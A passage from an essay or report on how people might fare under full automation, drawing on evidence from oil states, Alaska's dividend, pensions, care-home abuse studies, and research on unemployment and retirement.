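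Other countries show a similar pattern. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that countries that made large oil discoveries had, on average, a level of democracy 8 per cent lower than they would have had otherwise. India and Colombia, which were already fairly democratic, showed no significant change. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics, though it is too early to say much.

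Norway is a less reassuring precedent for full automation than it looks, because it has always depended on its citizens' work. Fuel exports were 13 per cent of its GDP in 1995, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait. Most Norwegian adults work, and the government still gets most of its money from taxing people and ordinary businesses. Its experience shows that a strong democracy can handle a large windfall, but not that it could manage without its citizens' labour.

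Botswana is a harder test. Its mineral exports, mainly diamonds, were worth 35 per cent of GDP in 1995, the highest figure in Ross's ranking of countries that rely on non-fuel minerals. It has held regular elections since independence in 1966, a year before geologists found its first big diamond deposit. The same party won all of them until October 2024, when it lost badly and left office peacefully. The defeat shows that voters could remove a government that relied on diamond revenue, but diamond sales had slumped by then, which perhaps made it easier.

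### The Alaska dividend

Alaska is the best example of a democracy that shares resource wealth directly. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the government may not spend. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, children included. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so its government depends unusually little on taxing residents.

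Alaska's dividend was very popular. In an advisory vote in 1999, 83 per cent of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. The law also contained a formula for the dividend's size, and in 2015 each person received $2,072. Then oil prices fell, leaving the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed $666 million, roughly half of the money for dividends. Each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050, which cost a family of four more than $4,000.

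Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former senators sued, arguing that the governor could not veto a payment that the formula in state law required. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. The state constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for dividends coming out. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

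Legislators have not followed the formula since. In 2018 they passed a law that lets the state draw about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year. This money is now the largest source of funding for general state spending, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools, roads and police. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising to pay the full dividend, but the legislature would not accept the spending cuts this required. The dividend was $992 in 2020, rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, and was back to $1,000 in 2025, when the formula would have paid more than $3,000.

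Alaskans had nearly everything that supporters of a public fund recommend, including a visible yearly payment and free elections, yet the payment still halved in a single year. The fund survived because the constitution protected it, so anyone designing a similar scheme should protect the payments too. Politicians spent most of the money they cut from the payments on public services, which voters also wanted, though they could have funded both by bringing back an income tax. The state has still paid a dividend every year since 1982. Most Alaskans receive it on top of a wage, and voters might fight much harder for a payment that was all they had to live on.

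### How full automation would differ

Rulers of oil states still need some people, especially people with guns. Saudi Arabia took a risk when it cut allowances, because this reduced the pay of the clerks and officials who kept the state running. Bahrain relied on police recruited from abroad, many from countries such as Pakistan, partly because they were less likely to side with protesters. Machines that did police work would make it much easier to maintain a force that wouldn't side with protesters, and would weaken the fear of revolt that leads some autocrats to share oil money.

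People in oil states also benefit in two ways from other countries' need for labour. First, they can leave. Nearly 8 million Venezuelans have left since about 2014, as their oil economy collapsed, and many found work abroad. If every country had automated, emigrants would have no useful labour to offer, and richer countries might see them only as more people to support. Second, foreign governments, unions and customers can press for better treatment, as they did in Qatar. They could still do so under full automation, but they might have less influence, both in their own countries and abroad.

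The problem would also be less likely to ease over time than it is in oil states. The 36 countries in the 2022 study became more democratic as their oil production declined, and Drago and Laine point out that renewable energy already pushes oil states to seek other sources of income by developing their people's skills. They expect no such pressure with AI, since each new system would be more capable than the last.

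Other differences make the outlook better. Cuts in the Gulf and Alaska followed a collapse in the price of a single product, oil. A fully automated economy would make everything, so it would be less exposed to such shocks, although a financial crash or a war could still shrink its income. It would also be far larger, so payments to citizens would take up a smaller share of it and governments would be less tempted to cut them.

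Much of the leading AI industry is in the United States, and oil has done little visible harm to rich, long-established democracies like it. This is the best reason to expect that Americans would fare better than the citizens of a typical oil state. But no rich democracy has ever lived mainly on oil, so none has shown that voters can keep control of a government that needs neither their work nor their taxes. China, the other leading AI power, is not a democracy, so it lacks even this reason for optimism.

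Who owns advanced AI could make things better or worse. Oil states usually own their oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. A government that has to tax those companies may come to depend on them instead of its citizens. But if it took over the companies, or held much of their stock in a public wealth fund, it would have the kind of income oil governments gained in the 1970s, shortly before oil began to hold democracy back.

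## Pensioners and care-home residents: the analogy checked against the real institutions

No democracy has yet had to manage without its citizens' work, but every rich democracy supports many people who have stopped working, so pensioners are good evidence of how voters and politicians treat people who no longer produce much. Care-home residents are a harder test, because they need help every day and many can't complain if the help is bad.

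### What pensioners receive

Governments in 32 OECD countries spend an average of 8.8 per cent of GDP on public pensions, and this should reach 10 per cent by 2050, according to the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*. Italy spends 15.5 per cent, the United States 5.2 per cent and South Korea 1.7 per cent. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* reports that pensions account for about a fifth of all government spending.

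This money keeps most old people out of poverty, though less reliably in some countries. The OECD's *Old-age income poverty* counts people as poor if their income, adjusted for household size, is less than half the national median. By that measure, 14.8 per cent of people over 65 are poor on average across OECD countries, compared with 11.5 per cent of the whole population. A few countries pull the average up. The rate is 40 per cent in South Korea and 37 per cent in Estonia, but 5 per cent or less in Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands.

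In Estonia, old-age poverty rose by 30 percentage points between 2011 and 2022. This could happen without pension cuts because pensions there rise more slowly than wages, so pensioners fall further behind the longer they live. Of Estonians over 75, 45 per cent are now poor.

The same could happen much faster in an automated economy. Suppose the state pays everyone half the average income and raises the payment only in line with prices, while average income grows by 10 per cent a year on top of inflation. After ten years the payment is worth less than a fifth of the average income. It still buys as much food and clothing as before, but its recipients will be outbid for houses by the sea.

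### Why governments keep paying

Old people are more likely to vote than young people. In the American presidential election of 2020, 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government announced that it would stop paying most pensioners a winter fuel allowance of £200 to £300. The party did badly in local elections the following May, and in June the government restored the allowance to about three-quarters of pensioners, who had won it back without withholding any labour.

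Younger people also have reasons to support state pensions. Many expect to draw one themselves, and many would have to provide for their parents if the state did not. Unemployed people have had less protection. Between 2016 and 2020 the British government froze most working-age benefits but raised the state pension every year by at least as much as prices or average pay. Most workers don't expect to be unemployed for long, and many think that pensioners, unlike unemployed people, have earned their money.

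A pension doesn't have to depend on having worked, though. Denmark and New Zealand pay a basic state pension to people who have lived in the country long enough, whether or not they ever had a job, and both schemes have lasted for decades. Voters may still see the recipients as people who have done their share, since most of them have. They would not assume that about someone who retired at birth, as Moravec proposed.

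### Greece and Detroit

Greek pensioners had all these protections in 2010, when their government nearly ran out of money. Other European governments and the International Monetary Fund lent it money on condition that it cut spending. By 2013 it had cut larger pensions several times and abolished the Christmas, Easter and summer bonuses, which together had been worth two extra monthly payments a year. In January 2015 voters elected a party that had promised to end the cuts, and in July 61 per cent of them rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum. About a week later the government accepted similar terms because the banks were shut and it had nowhere else to borrow.

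Greece's highest administrative court ruled in 2015 that some of the cuts were unconstitutional, but it did not order the government to repay everyone for the earlier years. Even so, pensioners did not fall behind other Greeks, because wages had collapsed too. By the OECD's measure, 10 per cent of Greeks over 65 were poor in 2022, compared with 11.2 per cent of the whole population.

Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013 with debts of about $18 billion. Its population had fallen from 1.85 million in 1950 to about 700,000, so it had far fewer people to tax. Michigan's constitution forbids cities to reduce pensions that workers have already earned, but the judge ruled that federal bankruptcy law overrode it. The city first proposed cutting the pensions of its retired civilian employees by up to 34 per cent. Charitable foundations, the state and supporters of the city's art museum then promised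 about $816 million, partly to stop the city selling its paintings. The city eventually cut these pensions by 4.5 per cent, ended their yearly increases for inflation and withdrew most of the retirees' health insurance.

In both cases whoever owed the pensions had run out of money. This should be less likely under full automation, at least where the government can tax the machines. A country with few machines of its own could end up like Greece, with voters who want to keep their pensions and a government that has to ask foreigners for the money.

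Governments can also save money by reducing pensions that people have not yet begun to draw. By 2050 there will be 52 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64, up from 33 in 2025, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). Many governments have prepared for this by raising the pension age and lowering future pensions relative to wages. A pensioner notices a cut at once and can punish the politicians who made it, while a worker of 30 may not notice for decades. If everyone retired at birth, children and people not yet born would be in the young worker's position, because a government could offer them less while keeping its promise to every living adult.

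### Abuse and neglect in care homes

Most pensioners run their own lives and need only an income. Care-home residents also depend on staff, who can treat them badly even in a rich country with generous pensions. Few old people in Norway are poor, yet 60 per cent of the 3,693 nursing-home staff in a Norwegian survey admitted to at least one act of abuse or neglect in the past year, according to *Relatives’ experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes*. Some 47 per cent admitted to neglect, 40 per cent to psychological abuse and nearly 10 per cent to physical abuse.

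The most widely quoted international figure is similar. *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) pooled four surveys of 1,405 staff and estimated that 64.2 per cent had committed some form of abuse in the past year. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Abuse of older people* (2024) gives this as "2 in 3 staff". The figure is the share of staff who committed abuse, not the share of residents who suffered it, and it does not show how severe or frequent the abuse was. A home where 13 of the 20 carers each shouted at somebody once in a year would match it, and so would one where 13 hit people every week.

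Surveys of residents would be more useful, but Yon and colleagues found only four, all small. On average, 33.4 per cent of residents reported psychological abuse in the past year, 14.1 per cent physical abuse and 11.6 per cent neglect. These rates are about three to five times as high as among old people living in the community. But the true rate of neglect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 82 per cent. Residents are also frailer than people who live at home, so living in a care home may not be what puts them at risk. The surveys mostly left out people with dementia, which in England would exclude 59 per cent of care-home residents, according to figures in *Mortality among Care Home Residents in England* (Schultze, Nightingale and colleagues, 2022).

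A larger review, *Prevalence of Violence Perpetrated by Healthcare Workers in Long-Term Care* (Conti, Scacchi and colleagues, 2022), pooled 19 studies and estimated the prevalence of neglect at 20 per cent, verbal abuse at 22 per cent and physical abuse at 8 per cent. Some of these figures are low because, when a study asked about several kinds of neglect without giving a total, the reviewers divided the "yes" answers by all possible answers. A carer who admitted to one kind out of four therefore counted as a quarter of a case.

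Reported rates of abuse also depend on whom researchers ask. In the same review, 21 per cent of staff responses reported seeing physical abuse, compared with only 4 per cent of responses from patients and families. Residents may fear what staff will do if they complain. *Global approaches to older abuse research in institutional care settings* (Agaliotis, Morris and colleagues, 2025) found 81 different descriptions of physical abuse in 22 studies and concluded that nobody can yet estimate a worldwide rate.

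Australia has one of the better samples, with 391 residents or their representatives from 67 randomly chosen homes. *Experimental estimates of the prevalence of elder abuse*, a paper for a royal commission, estimated that 39.2 per cent had experienced neglect, emotional abuse or physical abuse. Most of this was neglect, and about 5 per cent reported physical abuse. The survey was designed for a different purpose, so its questions were not ideal. Still, it seems that between a fifth and two-fifths of residents in rich countries are neglected or treated harshly, and that far fewer are hit.

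Yon and colleagues report that staff who admit to abuse describe themselves as emotionally exhausted. Abuse is also more common where each registered nurse has more residents and among residents who need more help, so cruelty is probably not the main cause. Caring for people at home does not solve the problem. In Conti and colleagues' review, 64 per cent of home-care workers admitted to neglect, compared with 19 per cent of nursing-home staff.

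### Care homes in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how care-home residents would fare when everyone else was frightened too. *International data on deaths attributed to COVID-19* (Comas-Herrera, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the disease had killed at least 429,265 residents by April 2022 in the countries with usable records. In Belgium, Slovenia, England, Scotland and the United States, there was more than one death for every ten people living in care homes when the pandemic began. In South Korea there was about one for every 800, though the Korean count stops six months earlier.

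Many old and ill people would have died anyway, so it is more informative to compare care-home residents with people of the same age in private homes. Schultze and colleagues used the records of 4.3 million people over 65 in England and found that, before the pandemic, care-home residents were about 10 times as likely to die in a given month. In April 2020 they were 17 to 18 times as likely. The ratio was back to about 10 by June and did not rise again in the second wave. This suggests that better protection might have prevented some of the earlier deaths, although some residents had also become immune by the second wave.

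Government decisions contributed. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, English hospitals sent about 25,000 patients to care homes to free beds, many of them without a test. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the policy had been unlawful because ministers had not properly considered that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Yet many governments later gave residents priority for vaccines. Comas-Herrera and colleagues report that residents' share of COVID deaths then fell in most countries. Governments that had failed residents in an emergency were willing to prioritise them once there was time to plan and the remedy was cheap.

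### Inspections, rights and visitors

Inspectors visit American nursing homes unannounced about once a year, but managers can guess roughly when. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes make less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and that residents' survival rises and falls with that effort. Random timing would cost almost nothing, and they estimate that it would raise the number of lives saved by the threat of inspection from 850 to 954 a year, according to Decker's summary in *Improving Nursing Homes in America*.

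Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes prepare for inspectors by bringing in more and better-qualified staff, admitting fewer people and temporarily sending more residents elsewhere. Nearly all of this stops as soon as the inspectors leave. The ratings still help families choose, because homes that do better in inspections also tend to be better than their rivals at other times.

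Carers' pay may matter more than inspection. Ruffini (2020) estimates in *Worker earnings, service quality, and firm profitability* that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced deaths in American nursing homes by about 3 per cent, or at least 15,000 a year. Residents also had fewer pressure sores, perhaps because better-paid carers stayed longer and knew them better. This estimate comes from a different method than the figure of 850 lives saved by inspection, so the two are only roughly comparable, but the gap is very large.

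Legal rights have a mixed record. The American Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987 gave residents the right not to be tied to beds or chairs for the convenience of staff. The share of residents in physical restraints fell from about a fifth in 1991 to less than one in twenty by 2007. But by 2011 roughly a quarter of long-stay residents were taking antipsychotic drugs, which can also subdue people.

The same law gives close relatives the right to see a resident at any time. They lost that right immediately in March 2020, when federal officials told homes to keep nearly all visitors out. The ban protected residents from infection, but the isolation may have killed some of them. In counties with little COVID, better-rated homes had fewer COVID deaths than lower-rated ones but more deaths overall, according to *Nursing Home Quality, COVID-19 Deaths, and Excess Mortality*.

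Visitors seem to change how staff behave. For *The impact of family visitation on feeding assistance quality in nursing homes*, Durkin, Shotwell and Simmons (2014) watched 74 residents at meals with and without their families. The trade paper McKnight's reported that staff spent less than 8 minutes helping a resident who was alone and more than 19 minutes when a relative was there. Residents ate only slightly more with a relative there, 58 per cent of the meal instead of 53 per cent, and the difference could have been chance.

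More visiting does not always go with better care. Grabowski and Mitchell (2009) found in *Family oversight and the quality of nursing home care* that, among residents dying of dementia, those with more than seven hours of visits a week had more pain and pressure sores than those with one to seven hours. Residents without visitors also had worse care. Bad care may lead worried relatives to visit more often, so the study can't show how visiting affects care.

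### The analogy feature by feature

A person under full automation would resemble a pensioner in some ways and a care-home resident in others.

| Feature | Pensioner now | Care-home resident now | Person under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned claim | Usually decades of work | Usually decades of work | Only for those who worked before automation |
| Relatives | Often work and pay taxes | Often work, and may visit | Have time to help, but nobody needs their work |
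| Vote | Uses it more than the young do | Has it, but may be too ill to use it | Has it, if elections still bind the government |
| Savings | Often a house and some money | Often shrinking as fees come due | Large for some, nothing for others |
| Competence | Usually manages well | Often has dementia | Normal, but far below the machines |
| Ability to leave | Can move house | Can rarely move | Can change supplier, but perhaps not country |
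| Carers | Needs few | Paid staff, often overworked | Machines that somebody else may control |

The best reason to reject the care-home comparison is that healthy adults can read a contract, compare what they and their neighbours receive, organise a protest and sue. But they might not understand what the machines were doing. A resident with dementia can't tell whether the nurse has brought the right tablets, and a voter may be no better able to tell whether a 4,000-page budget written by an AI system is fair. The voter could ask another AI system to check it, but would then need to trust that one.

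A daughter who visits her father in a care home at lunchtime protects him because she is watching and can make trouble, whether or not she has a job. This protection would survive automation, and might improve because she would have more free time. But she and other workers would no longer pay the taxes that now fund most of his pension and care. Her visits also protect him because she does not depend on the home herself. If everyone were a dependant, the same company or ministry might feed and house them both, and she would then have to be as careful about complaining as he is.

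How easily people could leave a provider would depend on whether they received cash or goods and services. Someone who receives cash can change landlords, shops or robot suppliers, so each of them has a reason to treat her well. Someone who receives meals and a room from a single provider is much more like a care-home resident. Chan and colleagues report a milder version of this problem in marriages, where people who depend on a spouse's income are less able to leave an unhappy relationship. Even people who receive cash could change the government that pays it only by winning an election or finding another country to take them. Researchers have separately run experiments on the choices residents have within a home.

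Full automation could greatly reduce the ordinary neglect that care-home residents suffer today. Machine carers would not get tired or lose their tempers, and if they were cheap, a home would save little by having too few. Their records could also let inspectors check every day of the year instead of a few, so a home could not slacken between inspections.

On the other hand, a human carer can refuse an order, ring a resident's son or talk to a newspaper. Machines would do these things only if someone had built them to, and whoever ran the home might prefer that they didn't. Mistakes could also spread further, because a bad instruction to a million machines would harm everyone they look after on the same day, whereas a bad carer harms only the people on her corridor. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2020, when one national policy on hospital discharges affected all English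 care homes at once.

### Are pensioners safe because others still work?

The example of pensioners can support the hopeful view that people don't need to be useful to be secure. British pensioners got their fuel allowance back because politicians feared losing their votes. At the OECD's current ratio, people over 65 make up only about a quarter of adults, yet they have persuaded governments to spend a fifth of their budgets on pensions. Under full automation, nearly every voter would want state payments to continue, so a party that threatened to cut them ought to lose badly.

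The less hopeful view is that pensioners are secure because the other three-quarters of adults still run the country, so pensioners have never had to defend the vote on their own. Tax officials, police officers and judges have parents, and expect to draw a pension themselves. If a government cancelled an election to stop paying pensions, these officials might well refuse to obey it, as Berlin's civil servants refused to obey Kapp in 1920.

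The hopeful view seems right that voters will pay for people who do not work, for decades and at great expense, since pensioners' success is hard to explain otherwise. But that success can't show that elections would survive if machines staffed the tax office, the police and the courts, because every government that pays pensions today depends on working-age people to do those jobs.

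## Panel studies and natural experiments: what happens to people who stop working

Pensioners and unemployed people both have no jobs, but pensioners are usually about as satisfied with their lives as workers are, while unemployed people are much less satisfied. Money explains only part of the difference. The other causes could help show whether people would keep their status and find enough to do in a world without paid work.

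In September 2026, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed studies of unemployed people, retirees, dependent spouses and other groups who live without work or could do so. They chose the studies by their own judgement and do not claim to cover everything. They warn that the findings come from societies that expect adults to work.

### Marienthal

In the summer of 1929 the textile factory in Marienthal, a village about twenty miles from Vienna, closed. When researchers arrived more than two years later, three-quarters of the families depended on unemployment payments and only one in five had a member with regular work. Over the next six months the team collected records on 478 families, noted what 40 of them ate and asked 80 people to fill in time sheets, according to the history blog Migrant Knowledge (2020).

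The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel reported in *Marienthal* (1933) that people borrowed fewer library books, read newspapers less carefully and dropped out of most clubs. The cycling club grew, but only because its members got insurance. A team member noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, so the researchers hid and timed them with a stopwatch. The women still had a household to run, which filled their day. The psychologist Oeser noted in a 1939 summary of the study that many of the men had lost track of time and that 88 out of 100 carried no watch.

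Mass unemployment didn't bring Marienthal the revolution that many Marxists had expected. It had been a stronghold of the Social Democrats, but its political life faded. This is a bad sign for bargaining power, because people who have stopped organising can't threaten anyone. Poverty may explain this better than idleness does, though, since pensioners also have their days free and vote more than younger people do.

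### Latent benefits or lost income?

Marie Jahoda went back to Marienthal in late 1933 and concluded that only work of some kind could counter the villagers' resignation. She even supported a work scheme run by an authoritarian government she strongly opposed. In 1981 she developed this idea into a theory that people take jobs for the pay but also get five latent benefits from them: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others. She thought losing these benefits caused most of the psychological harm of unemployment.

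The psychologist David Fryer disagreed with Jahoda, arguing in 1986 that unemployed people suffer mainly because they are short of money, which leaves them unable to plan and with little control over their future. If he is right, a generous and secure income would prevent most of the harm under full automation, whereas Jahoda's view implies that people with such an income would still do badly unless they found structure, purpose and standing elsewhere.

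The evidence from Marienthal partly supports Fryer. The researchers classed families as unbroken, resigned, in despair or apathetic, and morale closely followed income. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, while families in the two worst groups had between 19 and 25. But a family that had given up may also have earned less from odd jobs.

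Peter Creed and Sue Macintyre tested the two theories against each other in a survey of unemployed Australians. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain best predicted how people felt, and that status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. European surveys suggest that social contact may have mattered little because unemployed people often see their friends as much as employed people do, and when they drop out of clubs and outings it is largely because they can't afford them. The Australian survey questioned people only once, so it can't rule out that depression made them worry more about money and see less purpose in their days.

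Comparisons between welfare systems also show that money matters. Factory and office closures around the 2008 recession raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Europeans have stronger safety nets, but they may also think differently about work. Stronger evidence comes from within the United States, where unemployment raised suicide rates less in states that paid more generous benefits.

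### Deaths after a workplace closes

Employers may be quicker to dismiss people who are ill or drink heavily, so unemployed people would have higher death rates even if losing a job did no harm. When a workplace closes, healthy workers lose their jobs too. Browning and Heinesen's *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (2011) used Danish records to follow about 33,000 men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. It compared them with men of similar age, pay, health and work history whose workplaces stayed open.

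In the year of the closure, the men who lost their jobs were 79 per cent more likely to die, and over the full twenty years, 11 per cent more likely. Chan and colleagues quote these published figures. The 2011 version put the increases at 84 and 10 per cent. According to that version, if 10,000 such men lost their jobs, about 36 would die in the first year instead of 20, and 1,167 would die within twenty years instead of 1,056.

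Of the 36 extra deaths in the first four years, 12 came from heart attacks or strokes, 5 from alcohol-related disease and 5 from suicide. Cancer deaths did not clearly rise. This pattern suggests that stress caused many of the extra deaths, since a sudden shock could lead to a heart attack or suicide within months but would be unlikely to cause a fatal cancer so quickly.

Most of these men found new work immediately. Their chance of being unemployed at some point in the year of the closure rose by only 19 percentage points, but their earnings fell by 13 per cent and were still 8.5 per cent lower ten years later. The Danish figures therefore measure the harm of losing a job rather than the harm of living without one. They suggest that the transition to full automation could be harmful even in a country with good unemployment benefits.

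The harm seems to be greater in the United States, where workers lose more of their income. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, estimates that death rates among displaced American workers were 50 to 100 per cent higher in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. *Job displacement increases mortality risk*, from the Finnish research institute VATT, reports that when a man loses his job, his partner also becomes more likely to die.

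### Chosen and forced retirement

Retirement usually goes much better. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing and employment* (2021) found that retired people in Britain were happier than people with jobs. In large American surveys, more than 90 per cent of retirees say they are satisfied, although most have lower incomes than before and many are in worse health.

Mo Wang followed two groups of about a thousand Americans each for *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process* (2007) and found three paths. About 70 per cent of retirees felt much the same throughout. Another 25 per cent or so felt worse at first and then recovered. The remaining 5 per cent improved steadily, often after leaving jobs that had made them unhappy. Wang found no group that stayed worse off, but Chan and colleagues point out that the samples included only people who lived for at least about eight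 years after retiring, which excludes anyone who became depressed and died sooner.

Average life satisfaction can also stay steady while many people's scores change. In a German survey, the average hardly changed among people who retired from a job, but 31 per cent reported a higher score than the year before and 31 per cent a lower one. Some of these changes are ordinary variation from year to year.

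People who feel forced to retire have worse mental and physical health than people who retire by choice, even after researchers allow for differences in income and earlier health. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they had no real choice, usually because of illness, redundancy or a relative who needed care. Choice seems to matter for mothers too. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were doing worse than mothers who had a job but wanted to be at home. These comparisons probably overstate the importance of choice, because unhappy people may be more likely to say they were forced into their situation.

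Retirement may also weaken the mind. The economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different pension rules and found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests where the rules encouraged earlier retirement. Comparing pension rules avoids the problem that people often retire because their memory is already failing. But countries with early pensions may differ in other ways, such as how long their older citizens spent at school. Later studies within the United States and Britain also found that retirement led to some decline, so differences between countries are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

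Retirees can find some of the latent benefits elsewhere. Those who volunteer for even an hour or two a week tend to be healthier, more satisfied and more likely to feel that their lives have purpose. But healthy, cheerful people are more likely to volunteer in the first place, so the benefit of volunteering is probably smaller than the difference between volunteers and other retirees. Looking after grandchildren now and then is associated with better mental health, but being their main carer is often associated with worse.

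### The norm to work

Unemployed people often have better days than their low life satisfaction suggests. In one German study, they were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but the two groups' moods over a whole day were similar. The unemployed were sadder than employed people while doing the same things, but spent more of their time on things they enjoyed. These two differences can offset each other. Suppose a man rates eight hours of work at 4 out of 10 for enjoyment and eight hours of leisure at 7, for an average of 5.5. If he loses his job and rates all sixteen hours of leisure at 5.5, his average stays the same.

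One explanation is the social norm that able adults should have a job. When people say how satisfied they are with their lives, they compare them with what they think their lives should be like, and unemployed people fall short of that standard even if they enjoy their days. If this is right, unemployed people should become more satisfied when they reach an age at which nobody expects them to work.

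Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, tested this with 26 years of German survey data. Among 696 people who went from long-term unemployment into retirement, average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 out of 10, although their days hardly changed and their incomes rose by only 6 per cent. People who retired from jobs stayed at about 7.2. The gain among the unemployed was clearest for men, whom society usually puts under more pressure to have a job. After allowing for changes in health and income, unemployed men with no earlier long spell of unemployment gained about 0.4 points when they retired, nearly as much as men in the same survey lost when they became single.

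This is the best evidence that status matters separately from income. It also counts against part of Jahoda's theory, because these people felt better after retiring even though retirement did not give them a timetable, colleagues or a shared purpose. Hetschko and colleagues go further and conclude that the norm to work is "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment.

That is too strong, because retirement also gave these people more security. An unemployed German could lose benefits for refusing a job, while a pensioner could count on a pension for life. Fryer thought this kind of control over the future mattered most. Among the 258 people the survey had followed since they last worked, average satisfaction was 6.31 while they were employed, 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 after they retired. They ended up more satisfied than when they had jobs, so they must also have gained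 something besides the standing they had lost, although some may already have been worried about their jobs when they answered while employed.

In a wider European study that supports the German findings, Chan and colleagues report that depression among unemployed people fell by 23 per cent when they passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant rise in state payments or social activity. These studies make it likely that the norm to work causes a substantial part, but not all, of the harm.

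### When other people are out of work too

If unemployment hurts partly because it breaks a norm to work, it should hurt less where more people are unemployed. Andrew Clark found this in Britain, where the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people was smaller in regions with higher unemployment. Unemployed people also suffered less if their partner was out of work. Other researchers found similar regional patterns in Australia, Germany and South Africa. In Switzerland, Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured the norm more directly, using regional votes on whether to cut unemployment benefits. The gap was smaller in regions where support for the cuts was weaker.

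The regional pattern may have other causes. When few people are unemployed, many of them may have had problems before they lost their jobs, whereas a slump puts all sorts of people out of work. The gap can also shrink because workers feel worse, as they sometimes do when people around them lose their jobs and they fear losing their own. The pattern doesn't always hold over time, either. What Works Wellbeing reports that the gap in Britain narrowed during the 2010s, when unemployment was mostly falling.

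Marienthal is a clear reason not to expect unemployment to be much easier when it is shared. Most families there were out of work, and many still fell into apathy. However, they were also very poor and lived in a country where people still admired hard work.

Deaths follow the opposite pattern from life satisfaction. In Danish areas where unemployment was above 9 per cent, men whose workplaces closed were about two and a half times as likely to die that year as similar men who kept their jobs. In other areas they were only 36 per cent more likely to die. Browning and Heinesen suggest that men in high-unemployment areas had more reason to fear a long period without work or a much worse job. Both findings could be true, because when many people are out of work, each may feel less ashamed but more frightened about money.

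### Depending on a spouse

People without an income of their own can find it hard to leave an unhappy marriage, which shows that people can have plenty of money and still have little power. In an American study of divorce, having a job made women more likely to leave only if they were unhappy. A wage seems to have given women an outside option, which they used only when they needed it. The wife's having a job had no comparable effect on whether the husband left.

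Dependence can also do more harm the longer it lasts. Chan and colleagues report that when American couples divorce after 50, the woman's standard of living falls by an average of 45 per cent and the man's by 21 per cent. Many of these women are working when they divorce, but they earn less because they spent years bringing up children. Similarly, if a country's people had stopped learning trades, they would find it hard to go back to work if the machines failed or their owners stopped paying.

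Some people like being supported by a spouse, but married men who depend entirely on their wives' earnings report more distress than men who earn about as much as their wives. Part of this may come from the norm that husbands should earn, and would fade if no husband did. The difficulty of leaving the marriage would remain, because it depends on what a person could live on afterwards.

### If everyone stopped at once

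Loss of status is the effect most likely to shrink, or even disappear, if nobody had a job. The German retirees felt better within about a year of retiring, so people may not need decades to stop judging themselves by their employment. But Germans already accepted that people in their sixties need not work, and no modern society accepts this for 25-year-olds. The expectation that younger adults work would probably survive while automation was only partial, and those who lost their jobs first would suffer most from it. People might also start ranking one another by something else, such as how many machines they owned.

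The benefits of a chosen retirement might not carry over to full automation, which would force everyone out of paid work. Still, compulsion need not be harmful in itself. According to a research poster by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, unemployed Germans gained even more from retirement when outside rules decided its timing. They had little to lose by retiring because they were already out of work. A surgeon who loved operating would have much more reason to resent being forced to stop.

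If employers dismissed people suddenly and nobody knew what they would live on, deaths could rise more than they did in Denmark, where most of the men soon had new jobs. The rise could be smaller if the government guaranteed an income in advance and everyone left work at about the same time, because fewer people would feel afraid or singled out.

The mental decline that follows retirement would probably also occur in a world without work, because a person's memory doesn't improve when other people stop working too. It might start earlier. The evidence comes from people who had worked for decades before they retired, so it can't show what would happen to those who never had a job. Much would depend on whether they found activities as demanding as work.

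Retirees are a worse guide to young people than to any other group. A retiree can look back on a career, and usually has a home, old friends and a sense of having earned a rest. Someone who left school with no prospect of work would have none of these. Unemployment also seems to do longer-lasting harm to young people than to older people. But employers today may hold a gap in work against them, and they might do much better in a world where nobody had a career to fall behind in.

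It would be easier for people to spend time together if nobody had to work. Couples who retire at the same time tend to be happier than those in which one partner keeps working, and with everyone free on weekdays, many more people could sing in choirs, play football and eat together. People in Marienthal had the time but couldn't afford to do much with it.

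## Randomised experiments: choice, cash and paid work

People who lose a job usually lose their pay, their daily tasks and some control over their lives at the same time, so it is hard to tell from panel studies which loss does the most harm. Experiments can change one of these things without changing the others. If researchers randomly choose who gets a job, a payment or more control over their day, and the groups are large enough, later differences between the groups are probably due to what people received.

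### Choice in care homes

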